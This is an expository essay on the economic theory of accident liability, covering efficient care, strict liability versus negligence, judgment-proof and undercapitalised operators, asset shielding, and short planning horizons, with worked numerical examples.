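# Who pays for accidents when the operator is short-sighted, risk-seeking or short of money

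## Accident costs and the incentive to prevent them

The economic theory of accidents studies how much a firm will spend on preventing harm when some of that harm would fall on other people. It grew out of work on accident law in the 1960s and 1970s, and it covers any business that can do serious damage by accident. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could do billions of dollars of damage. Because a court cannot collect more than the utility has, the utility treats such an accident as a loss of $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that costs more than it is worth once the neighbours' losses are counted, and then spend too little on keeping it safe.

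The utility is the operator, the firm that runs the hazardous activity. The neighbours' losses are external harm, meaning loss that an activity causes to people who are neither its owners nor its customers. Care is the money or effort the operator spends to make an accident less likely or less severe, for example on better training for control-room staff or a thicker containment wall. The activity level is whether and how much the operator engages in the activity, regardless of how much care it takes. The distinction matters because a firm can take great care in an activity that it should not be doing. For a driver, slowing down before a bend is care, and the number of miles driven is the activity level.

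### How much care is worth paying for

Care costs money and so do accidents, and the theory looks for the point where the two add up to the least. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, writes the problem as choosing x to minimise

x + p(x)h

Suppose an operator spends x on care and an accident would cause harm h. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, steeply at first and then more slowly. The expected harm, p(x)h, is the average loss over many repetitions. For example, a 10 per cent chance of losing $100,000 has an expected cost of $10,000. The basic theory assumes that operators are risk-neutral, meaning they regard that gamble and a certain bill for $10,000 as equally bad. Efficient care is the level of x that minimises x + p(x)h, the sum of spending on care and expected harm.

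The formula rests on two simplifications. The first is that only the operator can prevent the accident, which is about right for people who live beside a reactor but wrong for cyclists, who can also look out for cars. The second is that a dollar lost by a neighbour counts the same as a dollar spent by the operator, regardless of who ends up paying. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, argues that ignoring who pays is acceptable because taxes and transfers can correct the distribution of income. This is a reasonable answer about rich and poor in general, but a much weaker one about the particular family next to the plant.

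Suppose an accident would cause $1,000 million of harm, and its probability is 0.1·e^(−x) when the operator spends x million dollars on care. With no care, the probability is 10 per cent and the expected harm is $100 million. Each further million spent on care divides both by e, or about 2.7. The total cost to minimise, in millions of dollars, is x + 100·e^(−x). Another dollar of care is worth spending as long as it reduces expected harm by more than a dollar, so the total is lowest where 100·e^(−x) = 1. This gives x = ln 100, or spending of about $4.6 million.

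| Care (x) | Accident probability | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm | Operator's expected cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.35% | 13.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 0.18% | 1.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 4.6 | 0.10% | 1.0 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.07% | 0.7 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 0.02% | 0.2 | 6.2 | 6.0 |

At efficient care, the chance of an accident is one in a thousand, expected harm is $1 million and the total cost is $5.6 million. Further care would cost more than the harm it averts, since raising spending from $5 million to $6 million averts only about $0.4 million of expected harm. This example makes safety look cheap and assumes the operator knows p(x), which few real firms do. The argument depends on a large harm that modest spending makes much less likely.

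### Strict liability and negligence

Without liability, the operator's only cost is its spending on care, x, so it chooses x = 0. Victims then bear expected harm of $100 million, which $4.6 million of care would have cut to $1 million.

Accident law closes this gap in two main ways. Under strict liability the operator pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Its expected cost is then x + p(x)h, the sum society wants to minimise, so it chooses to spend $4.6 million on care without anyone telling it to. Under negligence the operator pays only if it took less care than the law requires, a level lawyers call due care. Suppose the courts set due care at $4.6 million. An operator that spends this much owes nothing after an accident, so its total cost is $4.6 million. One that spends less is liable for the full harm and faces an expected total cost of at least $5.6 million. Spending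 more than $4.6 million gives it no further protection, so it again chooses $4.6 million. The economist John Prather Brown proved in 1973 that both rules lead to efficient care in general. They differ in who bears the remaining expected harm of $1 million, which falls on the operator under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

Judge Learned Hand applied similar reasoning in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a drifting barge. He held that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the loss times its size. Under this rule, the operator in the running example is negligent if it spends only $3 million on precautions, because a fourth million would have averted more than $3 million of expected harm. It is not negligent if it spends $5 million.

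Under strict liability, a court needs to find only how much harm the operator caused. To apply the negligence rule well, it must also know what care the operator took and what care would have been efficient, and it may be unable to determine this for a complicated technology. Some precautions hardly ever enter the legal standard because nobody can check them afterwards. Shavell's example is how often a driver glances in the rear-view mirror; in a power station it might be how attentive the night shift was. An operator has much less reason to take such precautions under negligence than under strict liability, where they affect how often it pays damages.

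Both results assume that the operator can pay and that victims are certain to sue. Pollution can be hard to trace to its source, and people with small losses may not find a lawsuit worth its cost. Harm of $1,000 million spread evenly over five million people is $200 each, and most of them will not sue unless they can do so together. Suppose victims recover only half the time. A strictly liable operator then minimises x + 50·e^(−x), spends 3.9 instead of 4.6, and leaves expected harm at 2, twice the efficient figure. In principle a court can correct this by raising the award. Shavell shows that if an operator pays with probability q, damages of h/q restore the right incentive. If q is one half, the award would be $2,000 million, which helps only if the operator can pay that much.

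### Whether to engage in the activity at all

Liability rules also affect whether an operator runs an activity at all. Suppose that the activity in the running example is worth $5 million to the operator before it pays for care. Even with efficient care, running it costs society $5.6 million, so it should not go ahead. A strictly liable operator faces that full cost and does not run it. Under negligence, the operator spends $4.6 million on care, owes nothing further and gains $0.4 million by going ahead. Its neighbours bear expected harm of $1 million, so society is $0.6 million worse off even though the operator has taken due care.

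The problem with negligence law is that courts ask how carefully a firm blasted rock, but seldom whether it should have been blasting. To judge the level of activity, they would have to value its benefits. Shavell remarks that doing this for a manufacturer would resemble setting production in a centrally planned economy. Courts do not need to make this judgment under strict liability, because an operator that pays for all the harm has its own reason to compare the benefits with the full cost.

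How much this matters depends on the danger that remains after due care, which is trivial for mowing a lawn but not for using explosives. In line with this, American law applies strict liability to blasting, the storage of flammable liquids and the transport of nuclear materials, and negligence to most other accidents. But the law fits the theory only loosely. A motorist who hits a pedestrian faces negligence in the United States and strict liability in Germany and France, and the danger of driving probably doesn't differ enough between these countries to explain the different rules.

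### Customers and strangers

Liability is less needed as an incentive for care when the people at risk are the operator's own customers. In an example from Shavell, a product costs $10 a unit to make. Taking care adds $2 to that cost and cuts the expected harm per unit from $9 to $3. Buyers bear the harm, know the risks and have no right to sue. A careless firm can charge $10, but its customers face a full price of $19, which is the purchase price plus their expected losses. A careful firm charges $12, for a full price of $15, and takes the careless firm's business.

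If the same harm falls on strangers, such as people whose houses stand beside the road when a petrol tanker explodes, buyers compare only the prices, which are 10 from the careless firm and 12 from the careful one. The careful firm then loses its customers. Strict liability corrects this by raising the careful firm's price to 15 and the careless firm's to 19. A negligence rule also gets the firms to take care, but it leaves the price at 12. The low price causes the activity-level problem again, because someone who values the product at 13 buys it although each unit costs society 15.

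Market discipline protects customers only to the extent that they can see the danger. If they cannot tell which company's water heater is safer, no company gains by making a safer one, and liability becomes necessary here too. Shavell thinks buyers judge the risks of hammers and bicycles fairly well, but those of medicines, cars and professional services much less well.

Judging by share prices, firms also suffer more reputational damage when they harm customers than when they harm strangers. Researchers measure a firm's reputational loss as the fall in its market value minus fines and other legal costs. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied firms that British financial regulators had penalised and found reputational losses nearly nine times the size of the fines. These losses followed misconduct that harmed customers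 or investors, but not misconduct that harmed third parties.

Environmental violations are closer to the accidents at issue here. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated an older study of how share prices react to news of a violation, then applied its method to more recent data. Shares fell in both periods, but neither showed a statistically significant reputational loss on average. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' market value. The average may hide large losses at a few firms, and most violations are far smaller than a disaster. Still, a company that injures outsiders seems to lose mainly what courts and regulators take from it.

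A nuclear plant is an extreme case of this. A household two hundred miles away gets the same electricity whether or not the plant's neighbours are safe. Most of the motive for care therefore has to come from the law, through liability after an accident or rules that a regulator sets in advance.

### Limited liability and the limits of the basic result

Company law limits the effect of liability. Under limited liability, shareholders are not responsible for their corporation's debts, so they can lose only what they invested. A corporation that owes more than it has is insolvent, and its creditors divide what is left. In the United States, accident victims rank behind secured lenders and equally with ordinary creditors, according to Hansmann and Kraakman's *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*.

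*Incorporating Responsibility* (Verstein 2024) describes a well-known American case in which a negligently driven New York taxi severely injured a pedestrian, John Walkovszky. The fleet's twenty cabs were divided among ten corporations that paid out their income to investors as fast as it came in, and the court refused to let Walkovszky reach the principal shareholder's own money. Verstein accepts the argument for limited liability, that people would hesitate to finance any business if a single share could cost them their life savings. But the same rule lets owners run companies like these with little money to compensate the people they injure.

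The result that strict liability brings care to 4.6 and keeps wasteful projects from starting therefore assumes an operator that expects to pay the whole $1,000 million if the accident happens, gives that payment proper weight even if the bill will arrive years from now, and would not take a gamble merely because it is risky. Real operators depart from these assumptions, sometimes in more than one way. Some, like Shavell's utility, are judgment-proof, meaning that their assets and insurance are too small to pay in full the damages a court could award. Others have short horizons. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that shareholders can often liquidate a firm before a slow hazard shows itself, and that state law commonly ends their exposure three to five years after the firm dissolves. Still others seek risk because the owners would keep the winnings from a dangerous bet while somebody else absorbed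 much of the loss.

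## How thin balance sheets weaken the incentive for care

A strictly liable operator with assets y that causes harm h can lose only the smaller of the two. It therefore minimises not x + p(x)h but

x + p(x)·min(y, h)

where min(y, h) stands for that smaller amount. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes the problem this way. The idea goes back to his 1986 article and to J. S. Summers, who analysed the same effect in 1983 for a world in which nobody sells liability insurance. Once harm exceeds assets, its exact size stops affecting the operator's choices. A firm with $50 million loses the same amount in a $60 million accident as in a $1,000 million one.

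In the running example, where the accident probability is 0.1·e^(−x), an operator with $50 million minimises x + 5·e^(−x). It stops spending where 5·e^(−x) = 1, so x = ln 5, or about $1.6 million. The chance of an accident is then 2 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent at efficient care, and expected harm is $20 million. Care and expected harm total $21.6 million, against $5.6 million at efficient care. The operator expects to bear only $2.6 million of this, made up of $1.6 million for care and $1 million for the 2 per cent chance of losing its $50 million, and the other $19 million is socialised cost.

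An operator with assets of $10 million or less spends nothing on care, because even the first dollar would cut its own expected losses by at most a dollar. Expected harm stays at $100 million, as it would be without liability law. The table shows the cases in between, in millions of dollars.

| Assets (y) | Care under strict liability | Accident probability | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm | Operator's expected cost |
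|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 2% | 20 | 21.6 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 1% | 10 | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 0.5% | 5 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 500 | 3.9 | 0.2% | 2 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.1% | 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Between $1,000 million and $10 million, halving the operator's assets doubles the chance of an accident. The loss to society is small near the top of that range and large near the bottom. Going from $1,000 million to $500 million adds $0.3 million to the total cost, while going from $100 million to $50 million adds $9.3 million. The small loss at the upper end depends on the assumption that modest spending prevents most accidents. If safety were more expensive, an operator able to pay for only half the harm would leave more of it unprevented.

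Shavell proved the general version in 1986, for any harm and any accident probability that falls with care at a diminishing rate. Under strict liability, an operator with very low assets takes no care, and above that point its care rises with its assets. Under negligence, an operator with low assets ignores the legal standard and takes the same care as it would under strict liability. Once its assets pass a certain level, which is lower than the harm it could cause, it meets the standard in full. The model includes only assets that a court can seize, but owners also stand to lose any future profits that an accident would wipe out.

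Thin assets also distort the activity level. The operator with $50 million goes ahead with any project worth more to it than $2.6 million, although each such project costs society $21.6 million. The $5 million project from the last section, which a fully solvent operator would turn down, now earns its owners $2.4 million and leaves society $16.6 million worse off. A project worth $10 million would yield a net gain of $4.4 million with efficient care, but it produces a net loss of $11.6 million when the operator with $50 million runs it.

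Liability insurance could close the gap, but such an operator has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a person with assets of $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm, so 70 per cent of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the person would never have to bear. For the operator with $50 million, the share is 95 per cent. Buying full cover from an insurer that checks its precautions would raise that operator's expected cost from $2.6 million to $5.6 million. Shavell shows that under strict liability, a risk-neutral operator whose assets fall short of the harm never buys cover voluntarily, and a risk-averse one buys it only if its assets exceed some critical level.

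### Why negligence holds up better

Taking due care frees an operator from liability under a negligence rule but only makes liability less likely under strict liability, so even an operator who could pay for only part of the harm has a strong reason to meet the negligence standard.

Due care in the running example costs $4.6 million. An operator compares that with its cheapest careless option, which is to take the care it would take under strict liability and risk losing all its assets. With $50 million in assets, that option costs $2.6 million, so the operator skimps. With $300 million, it costs $4.4 million, so the operator still skimps, spending $3.4 million on care. With $400 million, it costs $4.7 million, so the operator meets the standard. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) gives the general condition for switching to due care. In the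 running example, operators switch when their assets reach 1,000/e, or about $368 million. An operator with slightly more than that takes efficient care, although it could pay little more than a third of the damage. Under strict liability it would spend $3.6 million on care, and expected harm would be $2.7 million instead of $1 million.

Whether a company is judgment-proof depends on the ratio of its assets to the harm it could cause. If an accident could cause $10 billion of harm, the threshold rises to about $3.7 billion, so even a very large company, such as a leading AI developer, can be judgment-proof against a large enough disaster.

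A negligence rule gives operators no incentive to take precautions that a court cannot check, or to limit how much they engage in the risky activity. Operators with too few assets for the rule to induce due care have the same incentive to be careful under negligence as under strict liability.

### Care paid for with money already at risk

Shavell's model treats care as effort, such as paying attention, which doesn't reduce the operator's assets. But many precautions cost money, and the economist T. R. Beard pointed out in 1990 that a dollar spent on safety is a dollar that accident victims can no longer collect. If an accident would bankrupt the firm, it would have lost that dollar anyway with probability p, the chance of an accident. A dollar of care therefore costs the firm only 1 − p, and victims in effect subsidise the rest. Miceli and Segerson show that this subsidy can lead a judgment-proof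 operator to spend more than the efficient amount on care under strict liability.

The subsidy equals the probability of the accident, so Beard's point, though correct in theory, matters where accidents are common and hardly matters for rare disasters. At a probability of 30 per cent, a dollar of care costs the firm 70 cents. In the running example, the operator with $50 million faces a 2 per cent risk and gets back only two cents on the dollar. Each dollar it spends on care also leaves it with less to lose, which weakens the motive to spend more. The two effects almost cancel, and it spends $1.60 million on care instead of $1.61 million. Only operators with assets between roughly $1,003.6 million and $1,004.6 million take excess care, and the excess is never more than about $1,000. The negligence threshold moves from $368 million to $371 million.

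There is also reason to doubt that firms behave as Beard supposes. His operator keeps spare cash in the firm, where it can be used to pay for an accident. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) argues that owners of a thinly capitalised firm would instead pay that cash out as dividends, as the taxi corporations in the Walkovszky case did. Each dollar of care then costs the owners a full dollar of dividends, and Shavell's original result holds again. The argument covers firms without debt. A firm that buys safety equipment on credit, on terms that do not depend on how careful it is, might still benefit from the subsidy.

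Miceli and Segerson add legal costs, which make matters worse for victims. Nobody gains by suing a firm whose assets would all go on legal fees. If the two sides' costs came to $20 million, an operator with assets of $20 million or less would never face a claim and would take no care. The range of assets at which operators take no care would then be twice as wide as in the table.

Risk aversion, by contrast, works in the victims' favour. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, shows that some risk-averse injurers who could not pay in full spend more on care than some who could. This is plausible for a person whose house and savings are at stake, but risk aversion matters less for a company, whose shareholders can spread their money over many firms. Risk aversion also has to be stronger when the gap between the operator's assets and the possible harm is larger.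 In the running example, the owners of the $50 million operator would choose efficient care only if they treated its ruin as a loss twenty times that size.

### Preventing accidents and limiting the damage

The model so far includes only care that makes an accident less likely. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) distinguishes this from care that makes an accident less harmful. A ship's radar, for example, helps prevent a collision, while its lifeboats reduce the loss of life if one happens.

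Limited assets weaken the incentive to reduce the harm an accident does more than the incentive to prevent the accident. Suppose an injurer has assets of 100 and a 10 per cent chance of an accident that does harm of 120. If less care doubles the probability, expected harm rises from 12 to 24 and the injurer's expected payment rises from 10 to 20. If less care doubles the harm instead, expected harm again rises from 12 to 24, but the expected payment stays at 10 because the injurer cannot pay more than its assets. A firm that would go bankrupt in any accident therefore has no financial reason to spend money on lifeboats or anything else that only reduces the damage.

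This can happen even to an operator that could have afforded the damage. Suppose that, in the running example, an emergency plan costing $0.5 million would cut the harm from $1,000 million to $400 million. The plan is worthwhile because it lowers the total of care and expected harm from $5.6 million to $5.2 million. An operator with $500 million could pay the smaller damages in full, so if it bought the plan it would bear the whole $5.2 million. Without the plan, it spends $3.9 million on prevention and faces an expected loss of $1 million, a total of $4.9 million, so it skips the plan. Only an operator with more than about $660 million would buy it.

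The operator without the plan also spends $0.2 million more on prevention than would be efficient with the plan in place. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest call this a substitution effect, and it is why they say, correctly, that potentially insolvent firms can take too much precaution even against unlikely accidents. But the extra prevention does not make up for the missing plan, since expected harm is $2 million instead of $1 million. For rare and very large accidents, their distinction mainly helps predict that precaution will fall furthest short in containment, evacuation and other measures that matter only after something has gone wrong.

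### Moving assets out of reach

All these calculations treat the operator's assets as fixed, but its owners can choose them. Suppose a company with $1,000 million moves its hazardous activity into a subsidiary with $50 million, and the courts respect the separation. The owners' expected cost under strict liability falls by $3 million, from $5.6 million to $2.6 million, while the uncompensated harm rises from nothing to $19 million.

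Van 't Veld and colleagues found signs that shipping companies reacted in this way to the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which in effect removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would cut oil shipments to the United States in vessels they owned or managed. A Texas trader offered to take on refiners' oil, and the liability for it, during the voyage for ten cents a barrel or more. Single-ship companies owned 29.6 per cent of the ocean-going tankers in the US trade in 1980 and 45.5 per cent in 1991. The law was only a year old in 1991, so most of the increase may have had other causes.

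Hiring a contractor can have the same effect as setting up a subsidiary. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, describe how Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone in 1973 to Life Sciences Products, a small firm that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and its fumes occasionally stopped traffic in the neighbourhood. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined the firm $3.8 million, which it never paid because by then it was worth $32. The case does not prove that Allied chose the contractor to avoid liability, and Allied was itself illegally discharging Kepone into the river that the contractor polluted.

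A third method is the spin-off, in which a company turns a division into a separate firm and gives the shares to its own shareholders. If old pollution claims go with the division, they may exceed its assets. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Environmental Spinoffs* (2020) cites 1994 estimates that put average clean-up liabilities at 1 to 22 per cent of the market value of a company's equity. It also cites a 1997 finding that few of the firms likely to have such liabilities disclosed them, although US disclosure improved after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Without disclosure, the new firm's lenders and trading partners cannot tell how thin its balance sheet is.

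Competition encourages all three methods. An operator whose expected cost is $2.6 million can undercut one facing $5.6 million. Van 't Veld and colleagues prove that, if size brings no advantage in production or safety, only the smallest, undercapitalised firms survive once a hazardous industry becomes liable for its accidents. Liability favours large firms instead if they are sufficiently better at safety, for example if a firm twice the size, spending the same amount per unit of capital, has no more accidents in total than the smaller one.

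Owners can also shield assets by borrowing, because in the United States a lender with a claim on a specific asset collects ahead of accident victims. Che and Spier (2005), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, describe how New York taxi owners used this rule in the 1990s, when taxi and livery accidents rose by 41 per cent. Most cabs carried minimal insurance. The valuable asset was the medallion, the transferable licence to run a cab, worth about $275,000, and owners often borrowed so much against it that victims could recover little. A jury awarded one permanently disabled man $3.2 million, but he settled for $132,000.

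Che and Spier show that paying victims before the lender does not always make them safer. In their example, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a taxi medallion and will earn $200 from the cab. An accident would do $1,000 of harm, and precautions that cost the entrepreneur $18 in effort lower its probability from 20 to 10 per cent. If the lender ranks first, it can always recover its $300 from the medallion, so it charges no interest. The entrepreneur then has $200 to lose in an accident, so the precautions save the entrepreneur $20 on average, which is more than they cost.

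If victims rank first, an accident wipes out the loan, so the lender asks for a repayment of about $333 to cover that risk. This leaves the entrepreneur with only $167 to lose. Precautions would save the entrepreneur $16.70 on average, less than they cost, so the entrepreneur skips them. Each victim collects $500 instead of $200, but there are twice as many accidents. On these figures, the average uncompensated loss is $100 when victims rank first and $80 when the lender does.

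So far the entrepreneur has borrowed only the $300 the business needs. But the entrepreneur could borrow $500 against the medallion and the future earnings together, spend the extra $200 on a house, and have nothing left to lose. In the general model, firms always borrow too much if they can put some of the cash beyond victims' reach, and the easier this is, the less care they take. Che and Spier propose that lenders keep their priority over victims up to the amount the business needs and rank behind them for anything more. In their model, none of the other financing rules gives the entrepreneur a better motive for care. The proposal also works better than making the lender pay for whatever harm the firm cannot, which would raise the repayment to $400 and leave the entrepreneur with only $100 at stake. Courts or regulators would have to judge how much a business had good reason to borrow.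 Che and Spier think an estimate would do, as long as it does not depend on what the firm actually borrowed.

### Small firms in hazardous industries

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) tested whether liability had pushed dangerous work into small firms across the American economy. They studied hazards such as workplace carcinogens, where disease appears many years after exposure. That delay gives a large company time to hand the dangerous step of production to a small firm, which may no longer exist when the claims arrive.

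Their regression covered the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, when the law was making employers and producers more liable. They measured how hazardous an industry was by how often its workers came into contact with proven or suspected carcinogens. Small firms entered the more hazardous industries faster. Che and Spier put the increase in the number of small corporations over the period at 20 per cent.

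A count of new firms does not show where their work came from. *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, provides some evidence on this. It found that firms facing this kind of legal exposure were more likely to buy in stages of production than to run them in-house. However, it used the same data as the earlier study and shared an author with it, so it is not independent confirmation.

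Others have proposed different explanations for the original result. Van 't Veld and colleagues note that small firms could have taken over hazardous industries by undercutting large ones, even if no large firm sold or contracted out anything. That explanation still relies on small firms escaping liability, but Hamilton's (1998) *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* does not. In his model every firm can pay for all the harm it does. If a change in the law raises the cost of a firm's last unit of output more than its average cost per unit, each firm does best by producing less, and new firms may enter to fill the gap. New firms can therefore enter even when every firm takes efficient care, so entry alone cannot show that anyone was avoiding liability. There is also evidence of the opposite trend in the oil industry. Che and Spier cite a 2002 study by Brooks, who argued that higher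 liability for spills led oil companies to bring more of the business under their own control, possibly because they needed to take more care.

Alberini and Austin studied accidents rather than the number of firms. They used reports of chemical spills from 1987 to 1995 to compare American states that imposed strict liability for cleaning up contaminated sites with states that required proof of negligence. Strict liability was associated with fewer spill injuries once the analysis allowed for the fact that states with bad spill records were more likely to adopt it. Without this adjustment, states with strict liability had more than twice as many spill injuries as comparable states.

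Alberini and Austin then estimated the strict liability states and the negligence states separately. Under strict liability, a 1 per cent increase in the number of small manufacturing plants was associated with 1.24 per cent more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no detectable difference. Under negligence, injuries were associated with the larger plants instead. This is what one would expect if strict liability had moved dangerous processes into small firms. The estimates are delicate, because the statistical routine produced an answer only after Alberini and Austin dropped some of their variables. State totals also cannot show whether any particular firm handed over a process. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* keeps the idea that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but adds that their number did not necessarily grow. That weakens the case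 for using the entry of new firms as the test, since existing small firms can take on dangerous work.

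## How short planning horizons discount future harm

A long delay before harm appears gives a large company time to hand dangerous work to a small one. It also weakens the motive for care in a company that keeps the work and has plenty of money. A bill due in 20 years counts for less today than the same bill due tomorrow, and the people who decide on safety may expect to be gone before it arrives. Their planning horizon is how far ahead they count costs and benefits.

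### Harm that arrives after the operator has closed

Economists describe the lower weight of distant costs with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which money loses value as it moves into the future. At 5 per cent, compounded continuously, a dollar due in 20 years is worth e^(−0.05·20), or about 37 cents, today. The chance that the operator will have closed by then works in the same way. If that chance is 10 per cent a year, the operator is still in business after 20 years with a probability of e^(−0.10·20), or about 14 per cent. With a discount rate r, a yearly chance of closing q and a delay of T years, the operator minimises

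x + p(x)h·e^(−(r+q)T)

Suppose that the accident in the running example causes its $1,000 million of harm 20 years after the operator chooses its level of care. An operator with assets of $1,000 million could pay for all of it, and without the delay it would spend $4.6 million on care. With the delay, it discounts the harm by multiplying it by e^(−3), or about 0.05. It therefore treats the harm as $50 million and spends $1.6 million on care, the same as a firm with only $50 million in assets would spend without the delay.

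Society also has reason to discount future harm, but at a lower rate. At 2 per cent, the harm has a weight of 0.67, and the best level of spending on care for society is $4.2 million. The table shows spending on care in millions of dollars.

| Who weighs the harm | Weight on harm in 20 years | Care | Accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society, discounting at 2% | 0.67 | 4.2 | 0.15% |
| Operator discounting at 5%, certain to survive | 0.37 | 3.6 | 0.27% |
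| Operator discounting at 5%, with a 10% yearly chance of closing | 0.05 | 1.6 | 2% |

At society's discount rate, care and expected harm together cost $5.2 million if the operator spends $4.2 million on care, and $15.1 million if it spends $1.6 million. Each additional year of delay lowers what the operator in the last row spends by $150,000, but lowers the socially optimal amount by only $20,000. Once the delay reaches 31 years, that operator spends nothing.

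Economists disagree about the right social discount rate, but the gap between the care society wants and the care the operator provides does not depend much on it. If society also discounted at 5 per cent, it would want $3.6 million of care, still $2 million more than the operator provides. That difference comes entirely from the chance that the operator will close.

It also assumes that claims end when the firm closes, so its owners take out the $1,000 million and nobody is liable for harm that appears later. In law, however, owners remain exposed for a few years after dissolution, as Hansmann and Kraakman describe. If that exposure lasts four years, the owners escape liability only if the firm closes in the first 16 years, and spending on care rises from $1.6 million to $2.0 million. If the owners instead sell the firm, a buyer who inherits the old liabilities and understands them will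 pay less. The lower price gives the seller the same incentive to take care as an operator certain to survive.

Bankruptcy can also let an operator avoid paying for harm. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985) the US Supreme Court treated a polluter's duty to clean up a site as a debt that bankruptcy could wipe out. A 2008 ruling limited this when the government pursued Apex Oil, a polluter's corporate successor, and the court held that an earlier bankruptcy had not ended the duty to clean up. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution*, found that the ruling lowered bond prices and widened loan spreads, the extra interest that lenders charge for risk. Lenders had therefore been counting on bankruptcy to wipe out some of these claims. The ruling applied only to certain pollutants, so they can still count on this for a good deal of other harm.

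Sometimes harm happens at once but is discovered late, as when a chemical seeps into drinking water and nobody detects it for 20 years. Society then has no reason to discount the harm and wants the operator to spend the full $4.6 million on care, but the operator still spends only $1.6 million because it will not have to pay until somebody notices. Courts could narrow this gap by adding interest to damages from the date of the harm. At 5 per cent interest, the operator would spend $2.6 million. The rest of the gap comes from the chance that the operator will have closed before the harm is discovered.

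### Future profits as something to lose

Looking ahead can also make owners careful, because if an accident closes the firm, they lose its future profits as well as the assets a court can seize. Shavell notes in a footnote that when an operator's gain from the activity would also go towards damages, the operator has both assets and gain at risk and generally takes more care. Future profits differ from that gain because victims cannot collect what the firm never earns, but owners have the same motive to avoid losing them.

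An operator has assets of $50 million and earns $10 million a year. If its owner discounts at 5 per cent and expects the profits to last for ever, they are worth 10/0.05, or $200 million, so the owner has $250 million at stake. If an accident would do its harm straight away, this owner chooses spending on care, x, in millions of dollars, to minimise x + 25·e^(−x), and spends $3.2 million. The chance of an accident is then 0.4 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if only the $50 million were at stake. An owner who discounts at 50 per cent values the same profits at $20 million, has $70 million at stake and spends $1.9 million on care.

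Hardly anybody discounts at 50 per cent out of impatience alone, but an owner who expects the business to fold soon for reasons other than an accident behaves as if they did. The yearly chance of closing adds to the discount rate here too. With a 5 per cent discount rate and a 10 per cent chance of closing, the future profits are worth $67 million, the stake is $117 million and the owner spends $2.5 million on care. If the harm would come only after 20 years, this owner values the stake at a twentieth as much, about $6 million, and spends nothing on care.

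Future profits give an owner a reason to take care only if an accident would take them away. In *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, Golbe and Filer cite a figure of only 10 per cent for the share of financially distressed firms that end in liquidation, and note that American shareholders often keep some interest in a firm after a formal bankruptcy. If the owners in the example kept half the value of the future profits, their stake would be $150 million and their spending on care would fall from $3.2 million to $2.7 million. A contractor whose profits come from personal skill and contacts can open a new company the next month and has even less to lose.

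The stake can also be larger than the harm. An operator with the same $50 million but profits of $100 million a year has a stake of $2,050 million at a discount rate of 5 per cent. It spends $5.3 million on care, more than the efficient $4.6 million. The extra care is wasteful if rivals would serve the firm's customers equally well after it closed, because society then loses little when the profits vanish. If nobody could replace the firm, some of the extra care is justified.

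### When poor profits are the nearer danger

The owners in these examples fear only accidents, but most firms that fail do so because they earn too little, and spending on care makes that kind of failure more likely. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a 2017 model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that includes both risks. In the model, the original owners lose the firm's future profits if it becomes insolvent, whether from accident costs or poor trading. A firm can take more care than a fully solvent firm would if accident liability is the main threat to its survival, but it takes even less care than the judgment-proof model predicts if the main threat is low profits.

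A simplified version of the running example shows how this can happen. In it, the operator has assets of $50 million, profits of $10 million a year and a discount rate of 5 per cent, and each million dollars spent on care raises its chance of failing for lack of profit by one percentage point. That failure would cost the owners future profits worth $200 million, so each million spent on care costs them $3 million, which is the million itself plus 1 per cent of the $200 million. As a result, spending on care falls from $3.2 million to $2.1 million.

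If each million spent on care adds two percentage points, the operator cuts care to $1.6 million, the amount it would spend if it had no future profits to protect. At five points, it spends $0.8 million. The future profits that made the owner careful now give it a reason to spend less on care, because spending less is the better way to preserve them.

Trout points out that Evans and Gilpatric had pollution in mind, where care is purely a cost to the firm. When the people at risk are customers, a safer product may sell better and so make failure less likely. They also assume that profits cluster around one most likely value. A firm that has staked itself on a new product is likely to either do well or fail, with little in between, and its care may then rise and fall several times as its assets grow. Trout thinks the main result still holds: firms that fear poor profits will tend to take less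 care than firms that fear liability.

### Managers with shorter horizons than owners

In a large company, salaried managers usually decide how much to spend on safety. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), quoted by Trout, the sociologist John Downer argues that managers hold their posts for a few years at a time and that companies must plan their strategy around investors and quarterly earnings reports. This makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for preventing very rare accidents, however terrible.

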